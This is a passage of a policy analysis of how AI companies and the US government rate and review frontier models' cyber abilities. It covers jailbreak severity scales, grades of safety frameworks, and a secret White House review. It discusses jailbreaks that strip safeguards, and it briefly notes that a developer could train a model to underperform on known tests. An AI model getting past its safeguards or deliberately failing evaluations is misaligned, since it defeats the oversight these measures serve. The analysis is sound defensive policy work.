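When classifying models, nearly all the companies consider whether a model can help novices carry out attacks and whether it can fully automate them. They also treat the ability to discover zero-days, vulnerabilities the software's makers do not yet know about, as a major step up in danger.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 paper leaves many questions open. Several thresholds refer to well-protected targets, but the companies have not agreed on what counts as well protected. They also do not know how to convert a test score into an amount of real-world risk. It is unclear, too, how to weigh a little help to thousands of novices against a lot of help to one attacker.

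The hardest disagreement is about which baseline to compare a new model against, because that choice determines whether a test result looks alarming. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with a search engine, 50% with AI models already on the market, and 55% with a new model. The new model adds 45 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over existing models.

In its 2025 paper, the Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to choose the baseline a model is compared with. A company can fix the baseline at a certain date, or it can measure what its model adds to whatever exists at the time. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon lean towards the moving baseline. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not make possible, and Microsoft counts open-weight models among the tools already available. Fixed baselines are more common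 for biological weapons. For its High threshold for these weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

The argument for a moving baseline is that an attacker who cannot get help from one model will use another, so a company that holds itself to the 2021 standard may lose customers without making anybody safer. The argument against a moving baseline is that it allows the risk creep the Forum warned about, whereas a fixed baseline shows the total increase in risk.

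Companies often combine the two. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. These conditions seem sensible because they make a company admit when a competitor has led it to lower its standards, but they do not prevent it from lowering them.

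The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the prevailing standard and share enough information for others to see what that standard is. This would prevent a company from undercutting the rest, but would not establish whether the standard is good enough.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for the AI company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 51%.

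The weakest area by that last measure was risk analysis, in which a company decides how much risk it will accept and how to tell when it has reached the limit. The best practices combined earned only 28%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, largely because companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them. Most companies also scored close to zero for looking for dangers not yet identified.

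Governance should be easier to improve, because many companies could copy their competitors. The best governance practices among the twelve companies would together score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling a dedicated risk officer.

A company with a low score may still be careful. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. The percentages also depend on the weights they chose and on a demanding comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that no longer applies.

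The study is better evidence on the narrower question of whether an outsider could predict from a framework what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues found that this is usually difficult. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they often do not make clear who can veto a decision. A government that hopes to rely on the frameworks therefore cannot easily tell whether a company has broken its own rules.

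### Why the classes did not settle the June dispute

When officials confronted Anthropic in June 2026, the two sides disagreed about how much of the underlying model's ability the jailbreak had released, not about how capable the model was. Capability classes do not measure what a jailbreak releases, because a model stays in the same class after someone finds a flaw in its safeguards.

A jailbreak does matter for the later judgement about whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. But the frameworks are vague about how to make this judgement. OpenAI's requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's main policy apparently set no standard for cyber. Neither side had a written rule, accepted by the other, on whether one working bypass meant that the safeguards had failed.

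The frameworks also barely cover foreign military intelligence, the threat that Lutnick cited in his letter. Company thresholds mostly concern people with little skill, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they generally do not address highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these may be able to do the most harm.

Officials also could not use one company's classes to judge another's model. They could not tell from OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 whether the model was "Mythos-like", because Anthropic had no matching class for Mythos. The government had not yet built the tests for its own threshold, and the United States had no official hazard levels like those some reformers now propose.

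## The case for a shared industry scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and its partners proposed rating individual jailbreaks because a model's capability class does not show how much capability a particular jailbreak unlocks. The Frontier Model Forum later drafted a scale for the whole industry. The companies argue that a shared scale would help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first and help governments judge when a finding calls for action and when a patch is enough.

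### Why rate jailbreaks at all

The argument rests on the expectation that jailbreaks will never go away. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a finite set of rules always misses some of them. If a government recalled a product whenever someone found a jailbreak, it would eventually recall every product.

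Jailbreaks are also numerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A security team with that many findings has to choose where to start. Suppose one person posts a prompt online that makes a model write crude ransomware, which several weaker models would also write, while another privately reports a technique that gets the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software. The engineers should work on the hospital software technique first, even though the ransomware prompt will probably get more press coverage.

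Patching also has drawbacks. Anthropic's June fix, for example, blocked some ordinary coding requests. A team that treats every finding as an emergency will gradually make its model worse for programmers and defenders. A scale would give the team a reason to leave a minor flaw for the next scheduled update.

A single company could get these benefits from a private scale, but companies also need to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a brief on incident reporting and response from May 2026, a month before the dispute. So the industry had ways to pass on a warning, but no common label for how urgent it was. An engineer at Microsoft who heard from Google about a "severe" jailbreak could not be sure what Google meant.

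A shared scale would give governments a better question to ask about jailbreaks. The partners' scale focuses on the outcome and impact of a jailbreak, not simply on whether one is possible, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). In June, the NSA told officials that users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, while Anthropic argued about what those users would get. Under a shared scale, both sides would have needed to test how well other available models do the tasks in the Amazon report. Anthropic published the results of such a test eighteen days after the export control order. With an agreed scale, officials could have asked for the test before they acted, if they were willing to wait.

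Anthropic expects the lack of a standard to become a bigger problem as more companies release models with strong cyber abilities. That is plausible, because officials spent more than two weeks on a single disputed jailbreak of one model in June.

### How Cyber Jailbreak Severity works

To rate a jailbreak on Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a rater scores it on four axes, adds the scores and converts the sum into one of five levels. Two axes, capability gain and breadth, describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker. The other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

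The baseline for capability gain includes vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. Anthropic reserves the highest score, 4, for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work, or significantly speed experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses the result. Output quality also counts. If a model lists forty supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the score is lower because the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out. A jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

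If capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and scores the finding CJS-0, no matter how easy the jailbreak is to use or how many people know about it.

CJS takes expert attackers into account, while most companies' capability thresholds concern attackers with little skill. This brings the scale somewhat closer to the threat in Lutnick's letter, because a foreign intelligence service already employs skilled hackers and would use a model mainly to speed up their work.

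Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique does more damage because an attacker can repeat it against many targets, and because it is more likely to cover every step of an attack. Someone who wants to hold a hospital's files to ransom has to get into the network, take control of more machines and then encrypt the data. If a jailbreak helps only with getting in, the attacker still has to do the other two steps without it.

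Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Anthropic separates skill in prompting from skill in hacking, which it counts under capability gain, because a person may have one without the other.

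Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Mitchell describes three levels. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score. One that a red team (testers who play the attacker) could find with standard effort gets an intermediate score. The score is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's score even if the model hasn't changed. Scoring a confidential jailbreak at 0 is reasonable as long as the reporter stays quiet and no attacker finds the same technique independently, but a developer cannot be sure of either.

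The five levels are CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant five, for example, a CJS-4 would be 25 times as serious as a CJS-2.

Because raters add the scores, ease of use can make up for a modest capability gain. A jailbreak that gives a small advantage to anyone who copies a public prompt could get the same total as one that gives a large advantage to a few skilled people. In February, the Frontier Model Forum had left open how to weigh such jailbreaks against each other. Adding the scores in effect answers that question, though Anthropic does not defend it as an answer.

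The sum is a floor. Raters may move a jailbreak to a higher level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may never move it to a lower one. Anthropic's examples of good reasons to raise a rating include:

- The output is alarming by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in software that many people use, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in sight, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.
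- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other flaws that the developer has not yet fixed.

Mitchell mentions two of Anthropic's worked examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form, rates CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

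The Amazon finding could have been rated near either end of the scale. If Anthropic's tests are right, capability gain would be zero and the rater would stop. If the account in Fox Business is right, and the workaround reached the stronger model's full cyber abilities, capability gain would be at or near the maximum. Officials could not have used CJS to determine which account was true, but it would have shown them how much the rating depended on the answer.

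### Log4Shell in three versions

The model behaves in essentially the same way in all three versions of Anthropic's Log4Shell example. The two set in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, get a more severe rating than the one set today, which is rated CJS-0.

The 2021 cases also suggest why Anthropic lets raters raise a score. A jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell would get 0 for breadth, which would lower the sum. But Log4Shell was a critical flaw in software that ran almost everywhere, so an attacker would not have needed another. Anthropic's first reason for raising a rating fits this case almost exactly.

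Today's case is easy to rate because anyone can check that scanners detect Log4Shell. The 2021 cases would be much harder in practice. Anthropic assumes that nothing else could find the flaw, but a real rater would have to try the alternatives, and a rival model that fails to find a flaw in an afternoon might find it with better prompting or more time. Two honest raters could therefore disagree. A rater in a hurry could overrate a jailbreak by not trying hard enough with the other models, or underrate it by giving them hints that an attacker would not have.

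### The Forum's cross-company scale

Tom's Hardware calls the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework strikingly similar to CJS. It suggests that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, may have helped write the framework, but had no confirmation of this. A cross-company scale matters because it brings in OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners in June.

Version 1.0 of the Forum's framework is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and refine it.

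Raters score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope make up its severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find it and turn it into an attack. Raters then add the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical.

The Forum considers capability gain the most important component, and measures it against what attackers can already get on the open or black market. For example, criminals can already rent a service that floods a website with traffic until it stops working, so a jailbroken model that can only do the same gets a 0. The score goes up if the model lets an attacker mount a stronger attack than the ones for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and that companies should handle it through their usual policies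 and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity (July 2026) | Jailbreak Rating Framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest score (4): expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Highest score (3): attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth, or capability scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: works for one action or target; 3: works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
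| Ease of weaponization, or of deployment | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI models | 0: a knowledgeable person must steer the model; 3: a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; highest score: already public | 0: takes heavy spending on AI use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure; 3: anyone can look it up |
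| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4; raters may raise the level but not lower it | Low to critical |

The most interesting change is at the top of the capability-gain scale, where the Forum compares a jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards, rather than with human experts as Anthropic does. The Forum's comparison is much closer to what worried officials in June. Under its draft, a jailbreak that really unlocked Mythos's unrestricted abilities, as David Sacks had described, would get a 3. Testers could check such a claim directly by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5 and to a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

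The Forum also gives capability gain more control over the final rating. Suppose raters just added up four scores from 0 to 3. A public, foolproof jailbreak that works across many kinds of attack but offers only a slight gain would get 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. One that unlocks nearly everything a model can do within one kind of attack, but takes skill to find and use, might get 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Most governments would worry more about the second jailbreak. The Forum's approach should reduce this problem, because a large capability gain would set a minimum rating and a small one would set a maximum. Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its raters, who can raise a score that seems too low.

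Ease of discovery is now judged less by whether a jailbreak is secret and more by how much it costs to find. Outsiders can measure that cost, as FAR.AI did for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but they cannot easily tell whether someone is keeping a jailbreak secret.

### What a rating sets in motion

A rating is useful only if it changes what someone does. On June 30, Anthropic said it would use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks, but it promised immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The Forum's scale is meant to help companies rank jailbreaks and decide which to fix first, with those rated zero going through their ordinary security processes.

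Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate a power grid or the banking system. The four axes measure what a jailbreak would make possible, not whether an attack is under way, so a jailbreak could in principle score CJS-4 while known only to the people who found it. If Anthropic waits for active harm before treating a jailbreak as an emergency, its promise will take effect too late for the people it is supposed to protect. But the company says the example also has "other characteristics", so it may intend to act sooner. Anthropic could easily clear this up by tying the promise to a CJS level.

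Neither scale contains a rule on when a government should act. That is a large omission, because the lack of such a rule was one of Anthropic's reasons for drafting a scale. A rule would have to state, for instance, that an unpatched CJS-4 justifies suspending access to a model and that a CJS-1 never does. It would also need to cover intermediate measures, such as limiting a model to approved users while the developer works on a fix.

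Anthropic answers that the scale is a beginning. It hopes that the scale and its cooperation with the government will become the basis for systematic industry-wide rules, which it wants lawmakers to write into regulation and apply equally to every developer. It makes sense to agree on how to measure a problem before agreeing on what to do about it, but nothing ensures that officials would follow the scores.

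But a government may need more accurate scores than engineers do. A team deciding what to fix first only needs to get the order roughly right, and rating every jailbreak one level too high doesn't change the order. If a government suspends access at CJS-4, the same error would lead it to take a model off the market over a jailbreak that was really a CJS-3.

The history of software ratings gives another reason for caution, because CVSS has lasted as a common language for describing flaws but has been a poor basis for deciding when to act. For years, US federal agencies set their deadlines for repairing software largely by CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The US Cybersecurity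 and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a different decision method.

The jailbreak scales avoid part of this problem, since half of each score concerns how easily someone could find and use the technique. But they don't account for where a model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. This matters a great deal to a business that uses AI, because an attacker could turn the business's own model against it. It matters less to the dispute of June 2026, which was about attackers using a public model to attack someone else, because that danger depends more on what the model can do than on where a particular customer has installed it.

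### Companies grading their own flaws

The most obvious objection is that AI companies are writing the scale they will use to grade their own products. A low rating lets a company keep its model on sale with a routine fix, while a high one, after June, might lead to a call from the Commerce Department. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's private system for scoring its own vulnerabilities.

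Bias could enter through the scale's design as well as its scores. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other models could do the same things. Within weeks it had published a scale that gives a jailbreak a score of zero if other models can do the same things. This overlap does not make the rule wrong. Many security specialists with no stake in Anthropic made a similar argument at the time, and it would be strange to call a jailbreak critical if it gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. But a government might reasonably want to count other things, such as whether the developer can still control who uses the model, and the scale leaves them out.

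Part of the companies' reply is that the process is open. Anthropic has asked for criticism from academics, civil society and government, and the Forum is inviting public comments. Outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's June commitments to the government add some outside testing. Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, but considers it useful to communicate even the approximate severity of a finding.

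These measures help, but the company still controls the score. Anthropic reviews the HackerOne submissions itself. The rule against lowering a rating stops an executive from changing a CJS-3 to a CJS-1 afterward, but a rater who wanted a low result could get one without overriding the sum, by choosing low scores on the axes. Outsiders also cannot easily contest a rating while they lack a reliable way to report jailbreaks.

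Competition may be a better check. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the Fable 5 flaw even though Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic. A company that underrates its own jailbreaks on a shared scale risks having a competitor rate them higher. But all the companies would benefit from a scale that generally produces low scores, and competition would not prevent that.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber would hand the scale to an independent organisation, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of the most serious software risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome. The other founding members include people from NIST and the NSA, but also from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale there would therefore keep the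 companies involved while removing their control of the text. It might also prevent what Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome, in which every company and regulator has its own scale.

The choice of rater may matter more than who writes the scale. If the definitions are clear, an outside rater could use a scale written by the companies and still reach a score the companies dislike. The rater would need the jailbreak, a record of what the model produced and, for the top of the Forum's capability-gain scale, access to a version of the model without safeguards. The developer controls that version and has good reason to keep the jailbreak from the public until it has a fix.

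## The case for a confidential review led by the government

The Trump administration has chosen to have security agencies test new models in private, which avoids exposing working jailbreaks or unguarded models to the public. It set up this process in Executive Order 14409 and detailed it in a framework that it finished in the summer of 2026 and has refused to publish. Many critics accept that the tests should be secret but object that the rules for using them are secret too.

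### What the order sets up

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found that the government's early access to new models had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the industry and said the document was otherwise practically the same.

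In section 3 of the signed order, the White House gave agencies 60 days to build the review process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work and consulted the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

The process starts with the classified tests that the NSA's director uses to designate covered frontier models. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so unusual skill at designing pathogens would not qualify a model for designation. They also don't measure how well a model's safeguards work, so the order gives the companies' jailbreak scales no role.

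A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for protections against leaks and theft of intellectual property during this time. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

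The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not between that release and the public launch. If a company gives the NSA a model on March 1, its partners could have it by March 31, but the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else does.

All of this is voluntary. The last clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without a statute. The clause applies only to section 3, so it did not restrict other powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

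The order sets no pass mark and does not require an agency to approve a launch. Read literally, it gives the government early access to a model and some influence over who uses it first, but no control over its launch date. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer could not use the order to hold an agency to the 30 days.

### The unpublished framework

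On August 4, officials briefed a handful of technology companies on the finished framework and told them it would not be published, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. It is unclear how much those companies had shaped it. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But just before the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. The three may have commented on the draft without seeing the final text. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

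The public knows about the framework's contents mainly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relying on Axios, reports that the framework covers closed frontier models whose abilities could threaten national security and exempts open-source ones. Developers place a model in a secure environment where officials from several parts of the administration can test it, and the developers' own employees have only limited use of it during the 30 days. According to Semafor, POLITICO's sources said the review would cover only US developers' top products.

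The reported exemption for open-source models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so prior review matters most for the models that the framework leaves out. The exemption makes more sense if the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, but open-weight models have been only months behind them.

OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review before releasing it in September, and Altman called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say which models were reviewed. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has a copy of it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute has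 found weaknesses in several American models and may need early access to find more.

The most informative documents have come from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four federal bodies on September 1, arguing that the public needs to know how the government decides which models companies may release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

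In a letter of October 30, the national cyber director's office said it had found 30 relevant records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. It had to provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority behind it, the government identified only one document, a draft of the executive order from May 24, and withheld that too.

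The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They help show who chose the first customers for GPT-5.6. The messages began on June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview and five weeks before the framework was complete, and continued until at least September 17. The national cyber director's office says the names come from confidential customer lists it received. Apparently, companies sent their lists to that office and the government replied with the names it had cleared.

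The government's explanation for the secrecy has also shifted. In August, according to tportal, a White House official said the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. The official may have been referring to only part of the framework, or the government may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

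### Why test in secret

There is a good case for secret testing, although the White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. According to the October letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the letter understandably gives few details.

The government knows things about attackers that no company does. Suppose the NSA discovers that a foreign intelligence service is getting into water treatment plants through a flaw that the equipment's maker hasn't fixed. The agency could test whether a new model finds the same flaw by itself. If it does, criminals may soon find it too, and the repair becomes urgent. But publishing the test would reveal the flaw to other attackers.

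Published tests are also easy to game. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a company hoping to avoid government review has a reason to want a low score. If it knew the questions, it could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill almost intact. A secret test makes this much harder, as long as officials keep changing the questions.

Another argument for confidential review is that it can adapt faster than public rulemaking. A company's scores on hacking tests can jump within three months, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and a federal agency usually needs longer than that to propose a rule, collect comments and finish it. The NSA can change a classified threshold without these steps, though Ropes & Gray counts the lack of public comment as a drawback because developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered.

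Finally, early access gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. A hospital that uses a new model to find and repair its weak points before the public launch is safer after launch, even if the model's safeguards fail.

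A recent example shows why a confidential channel is useful. On December 2, the national cyber director's office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies did not name the affected systems, which seems wise while people still depend on them. However, companies could make such disclosures under almost any oversight system, so the episode supports private reporting more than this framework.

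Secret review by an intelligence agency has its own risks. The NSA breaks into foreign systems and also protects American ones, so it may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use instead of having it patched. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may be reluctant to give their models to an American spy agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models become an attractive target for hackers.

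Secrecy can hide a lenient review as easily as an unfair one. The Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing its research this year, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

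The case for secrecy depends largely on what the review is for. A Semafor commentary argues that its real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, both for defence and for its own attacks, and that there is little expectation that it will certify a model as "safe". If so, secrecy does the public fairly little harm, because the result doesn't affect the launch. But in June, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without the government's approval. If officials use the review to decide when a company may launch and who may buy its product, the company has a much stronger claim to know the rules.

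### What critics want published

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. De Mooy proposes judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What the order provides | What De Mooy wants |
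|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | Public categories of ability, a standard of evidence and a description of how the director decides |
| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A maximum period, with release by default when it ends |
| Who gets early access? | The government and the developer choose together | Published criteria for eligibility |
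| What if the decision is wrong? | No appeal and no enforceable rights | Written reasons, a way to end the restriction and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to publish anything | Yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes, reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

Almost none of this would reveal a test question. An attacker gains nothing by learning that a review took 22 days or that a developer can appeal. De Mooy would also let the government remove sensitive details from its written reasons. The arguments for secret tests therefore do not justify keeping the whole procedure secret. The framework is seven pages long and can hardly contain the full set of tests, but the government told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate out any part of it for release.

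Release by default is the most contentious of these demands. A small testing team could run out of time on a difficult model, and a developer could slow the team down by answering its questions late. De Mooy would still let officials restrict the model after the deadline, but they would have to name the legal power they were using and give their reasons. That seems a fair compromise, because it makes the government justify a longer delay without forcing it to ignore a danger. The order is formally more generous to developers, since its voluntary process cannot stop a launch, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may not want to launch against the government's wishes.

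The list of trusted partners is harder to publish. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, and a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also show thieves where to find it. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses it to the Democratic one. The think tank does not claim this has happened, only that outsiders would not know if it did. Published criteria would at least give the committee that was refused something to cite in a complaint.

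Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in a September 9 letter led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The groups argue that Congress needs these to write its own rules, and that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

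The argument about competition still applies to small companies that release open-source models, even though those models are exempt from the review. These companies have less need to know the rules, but they cannot rely on an exemption they have not read, and their next models may be closed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same complaint about the companies that officials left out of the preview. Secrecy may also defeat the government's purpose. People in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

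The order offers developers some certainty, because they can ask privately whether a model is covered. This helps a company that already has a working relationship with the government, but not a bank deciding whether to build its fraud detection on a model that could become unavailable for weeks, or a member of Congress trying to judge whether the reviews are any good.

### The comparison with encryption and chips

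De Mooy argues that the government already knows how to combine public rules with secret methods. For decades, US export rules have set public thresholds for sensitive technology, such as key lengths for encryption and performance limits for computer hardware. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length at which stricter rules applied without learning which codes the NSA could break. De Mooy proposes a similar public screen for AI, with the detailed tests kept classified.

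The comparison is weaker for the threshold itself. Engineers choose a key length and can read a chip's speed from its specifications, but they usually learn a model's hacking ability only by testing the model after training. A rule that covered every model scoring above 70% would mean little to a developer who could not see the test.

One alternative is a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which a developer knows in advance. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets it at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act at 10²⁵. De Mooy warns that such a threshold is only a screen. Developers can stay just below it, more efficient methods make it outdated, and further training can make a model more dangerous with little extra computing power. De Mooy would therefore combine it with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for major changes after training,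 and a review of how the developer plans to release the model.

Chip controls show how quickly companies adapt to a public limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just below the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. Officials could cite this as a reason to keep an AI threshold secret. But the government kept the chip limits public because manufacturers need to know what they may sell, and it could revise the limits when they stopped working.

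The government could publish the kinds of AI ability that trigger a review and keep the tests and exact scores secret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish descriptions of the cyber abilities that worry them, so an attacker would learn almost nothing new from a statement that the NSA reviews models able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities without human help. Developers would still face some uncertainty near the threshold, but much less than they do now.

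The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created a published export category for the weights of AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. When officials wanted to stop Fable 5 a year later, Anthropic therefore had no such category to check its model against before launch.

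## The case for review by a standards body or a federal agency

Publishing the rules of the White House review would help developers plan their launches, but officials could still change those rules or set them aside. Several company leaders and lawmakers therefore want a permanent institution that tests frontier models and treats every developer alike. By July, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed on much of this, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted the United States to set the terms and wanted rules only for the few models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagreed about whether the government should have the final say over a launch.

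### Hassabis's industry-funded standards body

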